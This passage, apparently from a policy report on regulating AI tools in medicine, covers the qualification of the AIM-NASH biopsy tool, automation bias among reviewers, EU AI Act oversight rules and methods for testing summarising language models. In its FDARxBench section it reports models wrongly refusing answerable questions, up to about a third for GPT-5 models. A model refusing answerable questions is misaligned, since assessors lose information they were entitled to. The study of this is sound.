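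PathAI justified this margin partly by noting that 0.1 is half the width of the bands for "moderate" or "strong" agreement. Those bands are arbitrary, so this is a weak argument. Its other argument was better: the highest and lowest kappas between pairs of experts had differed by 0.08 to 0.18, depending on the feature. EMA accepted the margin and published these results:

| Feature | Assisted | Unassisted | Difference (95% interval) | AIM-NASH alone |
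|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fat | 0.677 | 0.674 | 0.003 (−0.026 to 0.038) | 0.675 |
| Inflammation | 0.419 | 0.297 | 0.123 (0.069 to 0.173) | 0.416 |
| Ballooning | 0.563 | 0.414 | 0.150 (0.104 to 0.194) | 0.562 |
| Fibrosis | 0.653 | 0.645 | 0.008 (−0.026 to 0.039) | 0.636 |

AI assistance helped with scoring ballooning and inflammation, the two features on which experts differ most, but made almost no difference to scoring fat or fibrosis. It also helped with decisions that combine scores. Kappa rose from 0.370 to 0.532 for resolution and from 0.512 to 0.632 for a common enrolment rule.

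The gain for ballooning is well supported, because the earlier study of AIM-NASH alone found a similar gain (0.168). The gain for inflammation is less certain. AIM-NASH alone had almost the same kappa in both studies (0.412 and 0.416), while the unassisted pathologists' kappa fell from 0.402 to 0.297, so most of the apparent gain comes from a weaker comparison group. PathAI attributed the fall to the larger and more varied set of trials. In the small subset of slides that the same pathologist read with and without assistance, inflammation scores improved clearly with assistance, which supports a real benefit.

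For most biopsies, the assisted and unassisted scores came from different people, which is the main weakness of the design. The published methods describe 2,000 bootstrap samples but don't mention resampling the readers, so the confidence intervals may be too narrow to apply to pathologists in general. PathAI chose the reference pathologists partly because they had done MASH work for the company before. It funded the study with four drug companies, all of which helped design it.

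Results were weaker for mild fibrosis. Kappa for separating stages 0 and 1 from the rest was 0.497 with assistance and 0.539 without, and the interval for the difference extended to −0.129, beyond the margin. Assisted readers also placed more patients in stages 2 and 3, the usual range for enrolment. They correctly identified 9.3 percentage points more of the patients in that range, but correctly excluded 8.6 points fewer of those outside it. EMA considered it debatable whether the errors in individual stages were systematic or due to chance. Fewer than 1% of the biopsies were stage 0, so the study provided little evidence about the mildest disease.

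Some biopsies had no usable score, and leaving them out could have made the tool look better than it was. At EMA's request, PathAI repeated the analysis, giving each missing assisted reading the worst possible score and each missing unassisted reading the best. According to PathAI's *Follow-up Qualification List of Issues Response* (2023), the main study still met the margin on every feature.

### Replacing a panel with one assisted pathologist

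In practice, one assisted pathologist would replace a panel, so EMA asked how the assisted scores compare with a panel's. PathAI combined the unassisted readings of each biopsy into a panel score and compared both with the reference panel's median:

| Feature | Assisted pathologist and reference panel | Second panel and reference panel |
|---|---|---|
| Fat | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| Inflammation | 0.42 | 0.44 |
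| Ballooning | 0.56 | 0.53 |
| Fibrosis | 0.65 | 0.72 |

All four comparisons met the 0.1 margin, but for fat and fibrosis the panel's agreement with the reference was higher by 0.07, which is most of that margin. (The text of *Clinical validation of an AI-based pathology tool* gives the fibrosis difference as 0.09, which doesn't match the paper's own kappas.) A sponsor whose main endpoint is fibrosis would therefore gain speed and consistency but might lose a little accuracy.

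EMA's human medicines committee adopted its opinion on 27 February 2025, and PathAI (2025) announced it on 20 March. The committee will accept AIM-NASH scores as evidence in phase 2 and 3 trials, both for enrolling patients and for measuring outcomes, on several conditions:

- One central pathologist reviews every case, and laboratories use one scanner model, the Aperio AT2.
- The model stays locked, so PathAI can't retrain or replace it under the same qualification.
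- Each company that relies on AIM-NASH documents all changes to it, including minor ones, in its application for the medicine. Major changes may require a new qualification.

EMA also advises companies to check whether a drug's effect looks different when they use only the tool's scores than when they use human scores for the rejected slides. All the validation data came from the United States, so EMA recommends including pathologists from other regions in any future validation.

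FDA (2025) qualified the tool on 8 December, the first time it had qualified an AI drug development tool. According to PathAI (2025), sponsors can now use it for the qualified purpose without resubmitting the evidence about it. The company also calls it "as accurate as a consensus of pathologists". FDA says more cautiously that assisted readings agreed with expert consensus about as well as individual pathologists' readings did. The panel comparison supports FDA's version for fat and fibrosis.

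### When readers agree because they copy the tool

To measure consistency, PathAI had several pathologists score the same 79 slides with AIM-NASH. Kappas between pairs of pathologists ranged from 0.91 to 1, and every pair agreed perfectly on inflammation. Without the tool, the kappas for inflammation ranged from −0.05 to 0.47. But the pathologists may have agreed because they all started from the same AIM-NASH scores. The two-point rule makes agreement nearly inevitable, since even a pathologist who disagreed by one point on every slide would leave the scores unchanged.

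The reference panels worked without AIM-NASH, so if pathologists had copied a poor tool, their agreement with each other would have risen but their agreement with the reference would have fallen. For ballooning, both rose, which is good evidence that the improvement is real. A study that used assisted readings as its reference couldn't have provided this evidence.

But the reply supports the tool's scores, not the pathologist's review. Pathologists disagreed with AIM-NASH by one point in 15% to 22% of cases, depending on the feature, but these disagreements could not change a score. They disagreed by two points in only 0.27% of cases for fat (about four biopsies) and 1.83% for fibrosis (about 26). As a result, the assisted kappas are almost identical to those of AIM-NASH alone. The largest difference, 0.017 for fibrosis, may partly reflect the slides that pathologists declined to score.

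The pathologist rejects unusable samples and spots other diseases, which AIM-NASH doesn't do, but the study provides very little evidence that the pathologist catches wrong scores. FDA describes pathologists as "fully responsible for final interpretation", but under the tested workflow they would be responsible for one-point errors they could see but not correct.

PathAI could use its existing data to count the biopsies where AIM-NASH differed from the reference by two points or more, and how many of those scores the pathologists rejected, which would give *d* for large errors. It could also check whether AIM-NASH or the pathologist was closer to the reference in each one-point disagreement. If AIM-NASH usually was, the rule is protecting good scores. The case for the rule is already plausible for ballooning, where the tool clearly did better than unassisted pathologists, but weaker for fibrosis,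 where they did equally well.

### Consistent scores and patient outcomes

Patients care whether they develop cirrhosis or need a transplant, and a tool could score biopsies very consistently without helping to predict either. Regulators accept the biopsy scores as early evidence that a drug is likely to help, while longer trials track patients' outcomes. PathAI can fairly argue that AIM-NASH only has to measure those established scores, and that whether they predict outcomes is a separate question. Less random error in the scores should also make any real link with outcomes easier to detect.

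*AI-based automation of enrollment criteria and endpoint assessment in clinical trials* reports some direct evidence of a link. The tool's continuous scores predicted how long patients with stage 3 or 4 fibrosis survived without their disease progressing. However, a continuous score carries more detail than the whole-number grade a pathologist accepts or rejects. And even if a score identifies sicker patients, a drug that lowers it doesn't necessarily make them live longer.

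PathAI and several drug companies also used AIM-NASH without a pathologist to rescore finished trials. In a phase 2 trial of resmetirom, a MASH drug, the tool found that MASH had resolved in 26% of treated patients and 7% of those on placebo, compared with the central pathologist's 25% and 6%. In a trial of pegbelfermin, only the AIM-NASH scores showed a statistically significant benefit. In one semaglutide trial, the tool's scores showed a clearer relation between dose and response, but smaller effects at the lower doses. EMA found it reassuring that the changes went in both directions, which suggests that the tool doesn't simply make drugs look more effective.

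These comparisons can't show which scores were right when the two methods disagreed. The pegbelfermin result could mean that AIM-NASH detected a benefit the pathologist missed, or that it reported one that wasn't there. A constant error would largely cancel out when a trial compares drug with placebo, but an error that depends on the drug would not. If a new drug changed how liver cells look without making them healthier, AIM-NASH might score the change as improvement in every treated patient, and that consistency would make the false result more convincing. The validation paper acknowledges that drugs with new mechanisms could challenge the tool.

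A stronger test would use stored biopsies from trials that followed patients for years. Pathologists using the AI tool and a panel working without it would each score biopsies from before and after treatment, without knowing what happened to the patients. Analysts would then compare how well the changes in each group's scores predicted cirrhosis, transplants and deaths, separately for each type of drug.

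## Keeping human review from becoming a formality

A reader study measures how many of a tool's errors experts catch when they know they are being tested. In daily work, the same experts have deadlines and a queue, and they have learned over months of use that the tool is nearly always right. Their review can then become nominal oversight, which exists on paper but would not stop a wrong output.

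For oversight to be real, the reviewer needs:

- the information that would reveal an error, which usually means the source documents as well as the tool's answer
- the skill to judge the case without the tool
- enough time to do so
- the authority to stop the output, without asking someone whose targets depend on speed.

A reviewer can have all of these and still approve everything out of habit. The last condition is therefore that, in practice, the reviewer sometimes stops the tool when it is wrong.

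### How often experts follow wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, or to miss what the machine missed. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* calls these errors of commission and omission. An assessor makes an error of commission by accepting the tool's "low risk" rating after reading an inspection report that describes serious problems, and an error of omission by not looking for missing stability data because the tool raised no alert.

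Over-reliance on automation predates language models. In 2010, Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed studies of it from aviation, medicine and the military. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), they explained it largely by how people divide their attention. If they were right, telling people to be careful would be unlikely to fix it.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* studied physicians who had already been trained to use AI. In the trial, as described in NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, 44 physicians with 20 hours of training diagnosed six fictitious patients and could choose to consult ChatGPT. One group got error-free suggestions, and the other got suggestions with serious errors that the researchers had inserted. About 70% consulted the tool, and the group with flawed advice scored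 significantly lower. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice was worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals that did make that comparison and found that wrong advice pushed their accuracy below its unaided level.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians each answered 16 dermatology questions, then saw an answer with cited sources from an assistant called CORA and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong. When the physician was initially right and CORA was wrong, the physician gave up the right answer in 17 of 48 decisions (35%).

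Other studies found much less harm. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists read cases with and without an AI model. Accuracy fell with AI in only 32 of 5,264 observations (0.6%), and in 12 of these the pathologist had adopted the model's error. But the model was wrong in only 120 observations, so 10% of its errors made pathologists less accurate. That is still a good result, though the 120 include cases that pathologists would have got wrong anyway.

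*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* looked for signs that physicians in a real clinic were copying a chatbot's assessments. The notes of physicians who had an assessment were practically indistinguishable from the notes of those who didn't. This suggests that physicians weren't copying wholesale, but it doesn't show what they do when the chatbot is wrong.

The strongest evidence for assisted reading comes from breast screening. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez (2026) reviews a Swedish trial that randomised about 106,000 women. Readers with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and their reading workload was 44% lower. These benefits outweighed any automation bias the readers had.

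### Whether experts lose their skill

A reviewer who relies on a tool for years may lose the ability to judge without it. The best-known evidence is a study by Budzyń and colleagues of four Polish centres that introduced AI to help doctors spot growths during colonoscopy. The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists* reports that doctors working without AI found an adenoma (a growth that can become cancer) in 28.4% of procedures before the introduction and 22.4% afterwards.

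This was an observational study, so the patients may have changed too. Even with AI, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, fewer than before they had the tool. Either the loss of skill outweighed the tool's help or something else was different. The Hospitalist reports that detection fell further in centres that had started with higher rates, which the researchers took as a sign that expertise gives no protection. Chance would produce the same pattern, because a centre with an unusually good first period tends to do worse in the next.

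*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of an AI tool. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of procedures before they had the tool and 27.2% after it was removed. Inexperienced doctors improved while they had the tool, and adjusted results showed neither a gain nor a loss after it was removed.

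The Norwegian design is stronger because it follows the same doctors through all three phases. It doesn't rule out some loss of skill, since the confidence interval for experienced doctors includes a fall to about 23%. These doctors had also used the tool for only 100 to 310 procedures each, and skill might fade over a longer period. Loss of skill is therefore a plausible risk that an agency should monitor, but the evidence is too mixed to treat it as established.

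### What carries over to dossier assessors

None of these studies tested people who assess medicines. Assessors have some advantages over a doctor in a simulated clinic. They work over hours or days, they can return to the source documents, and a colleague often reads their report.

Assessors are also in a worse position than the participants in these experiments in other ways. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify, and a dossier can contain more than a thousand documents. Assessors also rarely find out that a rating was wrong, so they learn little from experience about when to distrust the tool. And the experiments contain far more errors than a good tool makes, which may keep participants unusually alert.

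GPT-4's suggestions also swayed the policy experts who used them to label interviews, so there is little reason to think that people who work with documents are immune. The effect probably runs in the same direction for assessors, but its size doesn't carry over, so an agency has to measure it among its own staff.

### Purolea and the difference between absent and nominal review

In April 2026, FDA sent a warning letter to a small maker of homeopathic products in Michigan. According to the letter, *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), the company had used AI agents to write its product specifications, procedures and master production records, and had not properly reviewed these documents. It had also distributed drugs without validating its manufacturing process. When investigators pointed this out, the letter says, the owner replied that the AI agent had never told the company that validation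 was required.

Besides problems with AI, investigators found insects and filth at the plant, and the company released products without testing them for microbes. Kalie Richardson, a lawyer interviewed in *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing* (Eglovitch, 2026), saw no objection in the FDA's warning letter to drafting documents with AI. In Richardson's reading, nobody had reviewed the documents, and nobody at the company knew enough to see that they were wrong.

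The letter's remedy deals mainly with one of these two separate failures. If Purolea resumes production, an authorised member of its quality unit must review and clear any AI output used for manufacturing compliance. Even if the owner had carefully read and signed every AI-written procedure, so that the records showed a review, the procedures would still have left out process validation, because the owner didn't know the law required it.

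Reviewers who approve outputs without properly checking them still leave complete records, so an inspector won't find a gap such as the missing signature that can reveal a skipped review. At the packaging site where a tool underrated production incidents, the quality team had approved every wrong classification. Burugupalli and colleagues include ineffective human review among the faults that a plausible final output can hide. To detect ineffective review, an inspector has to ask for outputs that reviewers rejected, or test whether they would reject a wrong one.

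### What Article 14 asks and when it applies

The EU's AI Act, a general law on AI that entered into force in 2024, has an article on human oversight. The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people assigned to this task must be able to:

- understand the system's capacities and limits, and notice when it malfunctions
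- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse it
- stop the system safely.

These points cover information and authority quite well, but they barely address time and set no measure of whether oversight works. A provider could supply a good manual, a warning about over-reliance and a stop button without anyone counting how many errors reviewers catch. The word "effectively" gives an authority some basis for requesting evidence that oversight works, but the authority would have to decide what evidence to accept.

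Article 14 covers only high-risk systems, and most tools for drug regulation probably aren't high-risk. A system can be high-risk because the Act lists its use in Annex III, or because it belongs to a product covered by the safety laws in Annex I, such as those for medical devices. EFPIA, the European drug industry's association, argues that tools used solely for medicines research and development are exempt, and that most would not be high-risk even without the exemption. The industry has an interest in that reading. EFPIA's *AI Across the Medicines Lifecycle* also asks regulators to clarify the exemption's scope, so the matter isn't settled.

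An agency's own sorting tool is not research, but sorting medicine applications is not among the high-risk uses listed in Annex III. The clearest candidate for high-risk classification is software that reads biopsies and is also sold as a medical device for treating patients. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give practical examples but are not yet final.

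No tool has to comply with Article 14 yet. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed the duties, they apply from these dates:

| High-risk system | Date |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| Products covered by Annex I | 2 August 2028 |
| Systems already in use before the relevant date | Only after a significant change in design |
| Systems intended for public authorities, including those already in use | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

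### What helps reviewers catch errors

People readily propose having reviewers make their own judgement before seeing the AI's output, but the evidence for this remedy is weaker than its popularity suggests. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which physicians used AI for either a first or a second opinion. Both arrangements improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources, but neither was clearly better than the AI alone. Chanda and colleagues had all their physicians commit to an answer first, and the physicians still abandoned a third of their correct answers when CORA was wrong.

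If assessors record their own judgement before seeing the AI's output, the agency can at least count how often they reverse it afterwards. An agency that can't do this for every file could hide the output on a random one in ten. Assessors would keep practising, and the agency would see whether their unaided accuracy was falling. The Decoder's *Doctors detected fewer lesions after routinely using AI during colonoscopies* reports that Omer Ahmad of University College London similarly recommends regular practice sessions without AI.

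**Links to source passages.** Links save time and carry real information. When most physicians judged that at least one citation supported CORA's answer, the answer was right 93% of the time, compared with 66% otherwise. But Chanda and colleagues also found that apparent support disarmed the reader:

| | Physician saw a supporting citation | Physician saw none |
|---|---|---|
| CORA right, physician wrong at first: adopted the right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
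| CORA wrong, physician right at first: kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

The second row rests on only 48 decisions, and the citations were not assigned at random, so physicians who already doubted themselves may have been more likely to see support in a passage. The gap is still very large. Reviewers also can't tell from links what the tool's search missed, as with LEXI's references, so the procedure should have them check at least one source the tool did not cite, such as the full list of studies.

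Explanations have a similar weakness. *AI Consilium* cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and adding visual explanations did not remove the effect.

In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians six cases with ChatGPT's recommendations, which contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. Half the physicians also saw a note on the model's accuracy in benchmark tests and, for each case, a traffic light based on ratings by three other language models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

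This is the best direct evidence for any remedy here, but half the recommendations were wrong. Suppose a traffic light turns red for 80% of wrong outputs and 10% of right ones. If half of 1,000 outputs are wrong, 400 of the 450 red lights are justified. If only 2% are wrong, 16 of the 114 red lights are justified, and reviewers may soon ignore them. The other four wrong outputs would get a green light, which could make them harder to catch than having no light.

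If reviewers must give a written reason only when they reject the tool's output, agreeing is always less work. Requiring a reason for either decision removes that difference, though there is little direct evidence that it improves decisions. The online workers who saw GPT-4's suggestions had to answer an extra question about them and followed them anyway. A useful reason contains a fact that the tool didn't supply, such as the page on which the assessor found the inspection date, whereas "Agree with assessment" could be pasted into every file.

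Sánchez notes that vigilance declines with fatigue, interruptions and heavy caseloads, but none of the experiments above establishes how many files a reviewer can safely handle. An agency can still rule out workloads that leave too little time for proper checks. If a proper check takes 15 minutes, an assessor can complete at most 28 in a seven-hour day, so one who clears 60 files is not checking them all properly. Reviewers should also work no faster than they did when the agency tested them. Managers will want to use all the time a tool saves to process more files, but some of it has to be kept for review.

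**Rotation.** Moving people between assisted and unaided work keeps their skills in use, and changing who reviews which files makes it easier to notice what one person tends to miss. However, rotation gives reviewers less time to learn how a particular tool tends to behave. The case for rotation rests on this reasoning, because the colonoscopy studies didn't test it.

Reviewers need protected authority to disagree. A reviewer should be able to stop an output without anyone else's agreement, and any appeal should go to someone who isn't responsible for throughput. Where a rule limits that authority, as the two-point rule does for liver biopsies, the reviewer can't count as protection against errors below the rule's threshold. A simple way to check whether reviewers have this authority in practice is to ask when an objection last delayed a batch or an approval, and what happened to the person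 who raised it.

Drapeau proposes that companies qualify a reviewer for a particular system, version and use, and reassess that qualification whenever one of these changes. Drapeau models this on the media fill, a test in sterile manufacturing in which operators carry out the whole process with a nutrient medium in place of the drug. The room, the process and the people pass or fail together.

General training is a poor substitute, as the 44 physicians who took a 20-hour course showed. Expertise in the task itself may help more. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation of breast-imaging decisions, more advanced radiology training was strongly protective, but only 20 residents took part. Drapeau wants to test whether reviewers under realistic time pressure can spot an invented reference, an unsupported claim about a cause, an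 altered fact, or a request outside the tool's intended use. An assessor who passes the test for version 2 of a tool on tablets would need a new test for capsules, and perhaps a shorter one for version 3.

### Planted-error tests

A qualification test shows what a reviewer could do on the day they took it. To find out whether the reviewer stays vigilant, a team can mix outputs known to be wrong into ordinary work and count how many the reviewer catches.

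The tool makes too few errors on its own to test whether reviewers catch them. At 98% accuracy, a reviewer meets one error in 50 cases. An assessor who reviews ten files a week would need about 70 weeks to meet 14 errors, and someone else would have to re-read all 700 files to find the ones the assessor missed.

A planted-error test works like this:

1. A coordinator outside the review team collects errors that the tool has really made and writes new ones like them, such as a summary that omits an impurity.
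2. Another expert confirms that each output is wrong and that the documents available to the reviewer would reveal it.
3. The coordinator attaches the outputs to copies of closed files and puts them in the normal queue.
4. The software records what the reviewer decides and why. Rejecting a file for an unrelated reason doesn't count as a catch.
5. The coordinator removes the test file before anyone can act on it, and tells the reviewer the result.

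The number of planted errors follows from the same arithmetic as the size of a test set. A reviewer who catches only 80% of errors has a 0.8¹⁴ = 4.4% chance of catching 14 in a row. Catching 14 out of 14 therefore shows, with 95% confidence, a detection rate of at least 80%. Thirteen would fall just short, at 5.5%. A longer test that allows misses fails fewer good reviewers:

| Planted errors | Misses allowed | Chance of passing if the reviewer really catches 90% | Chance if the reviewer really catches 95% |
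|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0 | 23% | 49% |
| 22 | 1 | 34% | 70% |
| 30 | 2 | 41% | 81% |

If the coordinator plants one error a week among the assessor's ten real files, the test takes 14 weeks, but the assessor meets an error in every nine files instead of every 50. Errors this frequent will keep the assessor alert, so the test will overstate how well they catch errors in normal work. Planting one error every four weeks is more realistic, but the test then takes over a year. A team of seven assessors tested at that rate would produce 14 results in eight weeks, but these would measure the team's average and show very little about any one member.

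The difficulty of the planted errors matters as much as their number, because a reviewer who catches 14 absurd mistakes may still miss a plausible one. The team should also count the correct outputs that reviewers overturn during the test, since someone who rejects everything will catch every planted error.

The most serious risk is that a planted error enters a real record. A false "low risk" rating could shorten the review of a real application, and a false entry in a batch record could lead to the release of a bad batch. Planting errors in copies of closed files, with an identifier that the live database rejects, is much safer than altering live cases. The coordinator should check that the number of files removed equals the number inserted. Tests involving urgent safety reports should run in a separate training queue, because even a short delay can harm a patient.

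Staff may see the tests as traps and resent them. It helps to tell them that tests will happen, without saying when, and to use early results to fix the process before judging individuals. If five of seven assessors miss the same omitted impurity, the screen probably makes the omission hard to notice.

Factories already test their inspectors in a similar way, by mixing defective vials into production, and the trials with deliberate errors show that the method works on documents. It is still unclear whether regular tests keep dossier assessors vigilant over the years.

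### Why override rates and review times prove little

Managers often monitor human review by the share of outputs that reviewers change, because the software counts it automatically. Suppose two reviewers each handle 1,000 outputs, of which 20 are wrong:

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs overridden | 20 (2%) | 20 (2%) |
| Tool errors caught | 18 | 2 |
| Right answers spoiled | 2 | 18 |
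| Wrong final decisions | 4 | 36 |

The override rates are identical, but B leaves the decisions worse than the tool alone would have. The CORA study provides a real example. In the 219 decisions where only one of the physician and CORA was right, physicians declined CORA's answer 92 times (42%). CORA was right in 61 of those 92 cases, so declining its answer this often was not a sign of healthy independence.

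An override rate of zero is also ambiguous, because a tool that is 98% accurate has a 13% chance of producing 100 outputs with no errors. If managers demand a minimum number of overrides, reviewers will invent some of them.

Review time alone is a weak measure of how carefully an assessor checked a file. A quick approval may mean that the file was easy, and a slow one may mean that the assessor left it open while doing something else. Time is informative mainly when it is extremely short, because nobody can read a 40-page study in 30 seconds. Logs are more useful when several signs are considered together. If an assessor never opens the source documents, gives the same reason on every file and approves faster as the month ends, the review is probably a formality, and a test with planted errors can show whether it is.

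### False comfort or necessary accountability

Critics say that human review mainly makes people feel safe. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* quotes one who complains that too many people see oversight as a panacea and stop worrying about the AI. Accuracy figures give this view some support. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, a trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), physicians scored 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while the model alone scored 92%, according to Sánchez. The counts from the CORA study imply that CORA was right in 87.5% of decisions and the physicians who used it in 82.6%.

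These comparisons favour the machine somewhat, because a written case or an exam question contains everything needed to answer it, but an assessor may have to notice that a document is missing and ask the company for it. Still, the comparisons show that adding an expert does not always make a decision safer.

The opposing view is that somebody must answer for the decision. Drapeau argues that people and models can share the work, but responsibility stays with the person who signs. A company whose medicine an agency refuses is entitled to reasons from someone who can defend them, and a patient harmed by a bad batch needs someone to hold responsible. FDA takes the same position in its letter to Purolea.

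Both views can be right, because accountability and error detection are different jobs. A named person can answer for using a tool, and have the power to switch it off, without being good at finding its mistakes. The signature is worth keeping for accountability, but it shouldn't be a reason to test the tool less or count as protection against its errors unless someone has measured how many the signer catches. If assessors catch few errors in the cases where the tool is confident, their time is better spent on the undecided files and on blind checks of a sample. The person who signs should see those results first and be free to refuse to sign.

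## Validating language models that summarise and answer questions about applications

LEXI runs on a language model, but its output is either "high risk" or "low risk", which a tester can mark right or wrong. Regulators and companies also want such models to summarise studies, answer assessors' questions and draft reports. A summary of a stability study (a test of how well a medicine keeps) might contain 30 true statements but leave out the one failed result that should have delayed approval.

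The outputs of these models can't be checked against a single right answer, because two good assessors would summarise the same study differently. Software can count the words that a summary shares with a reference text, but this can miss a reversed meaning, since "the tablets were stable" and "the tablets were not stable" differ by only one word. The output may also change from run to run, so one good summary is weak evidence that the next will be good. Omissions are especially hard to catch, because a reader can look up a suspicious number but may not know that another number was left out.

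### Testing a summary claim by claim

A team can still turn a summary into things it can count:

1. Before anyone runs the tool, two assessors separately read each application and list the facts that a summary must contain, such as a failed dissolution test. They settle their differences as they would for any reference standard.
2. The team runs the tool and splits each summary into claims that can be true or false on their own. "The tablets met the specification for 24 months at 25 °C" contains a result, a period and a temperature.
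3. A checker looks for the source of each claim and marks the claim as supported, contradicted or absent from the file. A page reference counts only if the page really contains the claim.
4. The checker marks which of the required facts are missing.
5. An assessor grades each error. A critical error could change the decision, a major one would send the review in the wrong direction, and a minor one would do neither.
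6. The team repeats the whole test on several runs of the same applications.
7. It asks the tool questions that the file can't answer.

The list in step 1 has to come first, because a finished summary makes omissions easy to overlook.

In this invented example, a tool summarises 20 applications once each. The summaries contain 600 claims, and the assessors listed 200 required facts.

| | Total | Critical | Major | Minor |
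|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims that the file contradicts | 10 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Claims with no source in the file | 8 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Required facts missing | 16 | 5 | 11 | – |

The file supports 97% of the claims, and the summaries include 92% of the required facts. But the seven critical errors are spread across six summaries, so 30% of the summaries could have misled an assessor about something important. Five of the seven errors are omissions, which a test that only checked claims against the file would have missed.

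The pass mark should therefore apply to whole summaries. Claims from the same summary also tend to be wrong together, for instance when the tool can't read a scanned table, so the 600 claims are not independent tests. The 95% interval for the share of summaries with a critical error runs from 12% to 54%. To show that at least 95% of summaries are free of critical errors, the team would need 59 summaries in a row without one.

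Running each application five times gives a fuller picture:

| Critical errors in five runs | Applications |
|---|---|
| In no run | 12 |
| In some runs | 5 |
| In every run | 3 |

A single run found six of the eight problem applications. Comparing the runs would alert the team to the five where the text varies. It wouldn't reveal the other three, where the tool makes the same mistake every time, so consistent text isn't necessarily correct.

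The unanswerable questions in step 7 should vary in difficulty. Easy ones are about topics that are not in the file. Harder ones include a request for the 24-month stability result when the file's data stop at 12 months, and a question about why the company withdrew a strength that it never withdrew. The team should mix these with answerable questions, because otherwise a tool that always replied "not in the file" would get full marks.

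### What FDARxBench found

*FDARxBench* (Xiong, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) presents a public test of finding answers in drug labels, which is one part of an assessor's work. FDA assessors use the label of the original medicine when they assess a generic. The test has 17,223 questions on 700 labels. One section of the label is enough to answer 9,888 of the questions, 3,400 need two sections, and the label does not answer the other 3,935. GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, drafted most of the questions and reference answers.

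Three experienced FDA assessors advised on the design and rated 50 draft questions for relevance, but did not grade the models' answers. They favoured questions such as how food affects a drug's absorption over ones such as whether the drug causes cancer in mice. After the team merged the "yes" and "maybe" ratings, pairs of assessors agreed on 88% of the questions, with a kappa of 0.72.

A GPT model then filtered the rest of the questions by the same instructions. Xiong and colleagues report an F1 of 0.85 for it against the assessors' majority, which sounds good. The published rates imply these counts:

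| | Assessors kept the question | Assessors rejected it |
|---|---|---|
| Model kept it | 34 | 11 |
| Model rejected it | 1 | 4 |

A filter that kept every question would have had an F1 of 0.82. The model's kappa with the FDA assessors was only 0.29, and about a quarter of the questions it kept were ones they would have dropped. The assessors shaped the test but did not review most of its questions.

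Xiong and colleagues gave ten models the questions with no label, with the full label, or with only the passages that contain the answer. The results for two-section questions were:

| | Right with no label | Right with full label | Right with passages supplied | Refused although the label had the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.3% | 42.7% | 72.8% | 17.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 46.1% | 80.5% | 30.8% |
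| GPT-5.2 | 45.2% | 41.7% | 80.6% | 36.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.3% | 25.6% | 66.8% | 17.9% |
| Average of ten models | 34% | 40% | 74% | 28% |

On one-section questions, the models averaged 53% with the full label and 79% with the right passage. Scores also fell as labels got longer. Newer models have since replaced these, so the percentages don't describe the tools a regulator could buy today. But the pattern suggests that validation should test separately whether a tool finds the evidence and whether it reads that evidence correctly.

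The two GPT-5 models did better on two-section questions without the label than with it. When given the label, they refused about a third of the questions they could have answered, which probably explains the lower scores better than poorer understanding does. The no-label scores show how much a model can get right from memory or guesswork, and a team testing on public documents should measure this too.

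On questions with no answer in the label, the models correctly declined 97% of the time on average. Claude Opus was the exception and answered 23% of them, although it also refused the fewest answerable questions. All the unanswerable questions contained a medical term that appears nowhere in the label, so they were easy to recognise as unanswerable.

False refusals can cause serious problems in a review. If 50 of 1,000 one-section questions have no answer in the file, a tool with the average rates will correctly refuse to answer 48 questions and wrongly refuse to answer 165. An assessor who accepts every "not in the file" response would be wrong more than three-quarters of the time, and might ask the company for data it has already sent.

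### When an AI grader can replace an expert

Tracing 600 claims at two minutes each takes 20 hours, and doing this for five runs takes 100 hours. Teams are therefore tempted to have a second language model do the grading, as Xiong and colleagues did for every score above.

They checked their grader against three reviewers with backgrounds in computer science and biomedical data science. On one-section questions, the grader agreed with the reviewers' consensus on 15 of 19 answers. It accepted eight of the 12 answers they considered right and none of the seven they considered wrong. On two-section questions, it agreed on 11 of 15. Pairs of reviewers agreed on 80% to 85% of the one-section answers and 50% to 88% of the two-section answers, so the human consensus was a less reliable standard for two-section questions.

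A grader that rejects a third of right answers would understate every model's accuracy. It can't have been that strict throughout, because then almost no score could exceed 67%, and several models scored about 80% with the passages supplied. The check is too small to give a precise rate, since eight of 12 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 35% to 90%. Xiong and colleagues also acknowledge that the grader may mark down an answer for being more complete than the reference, which could explain part of the drop when models could draw on the whole label.

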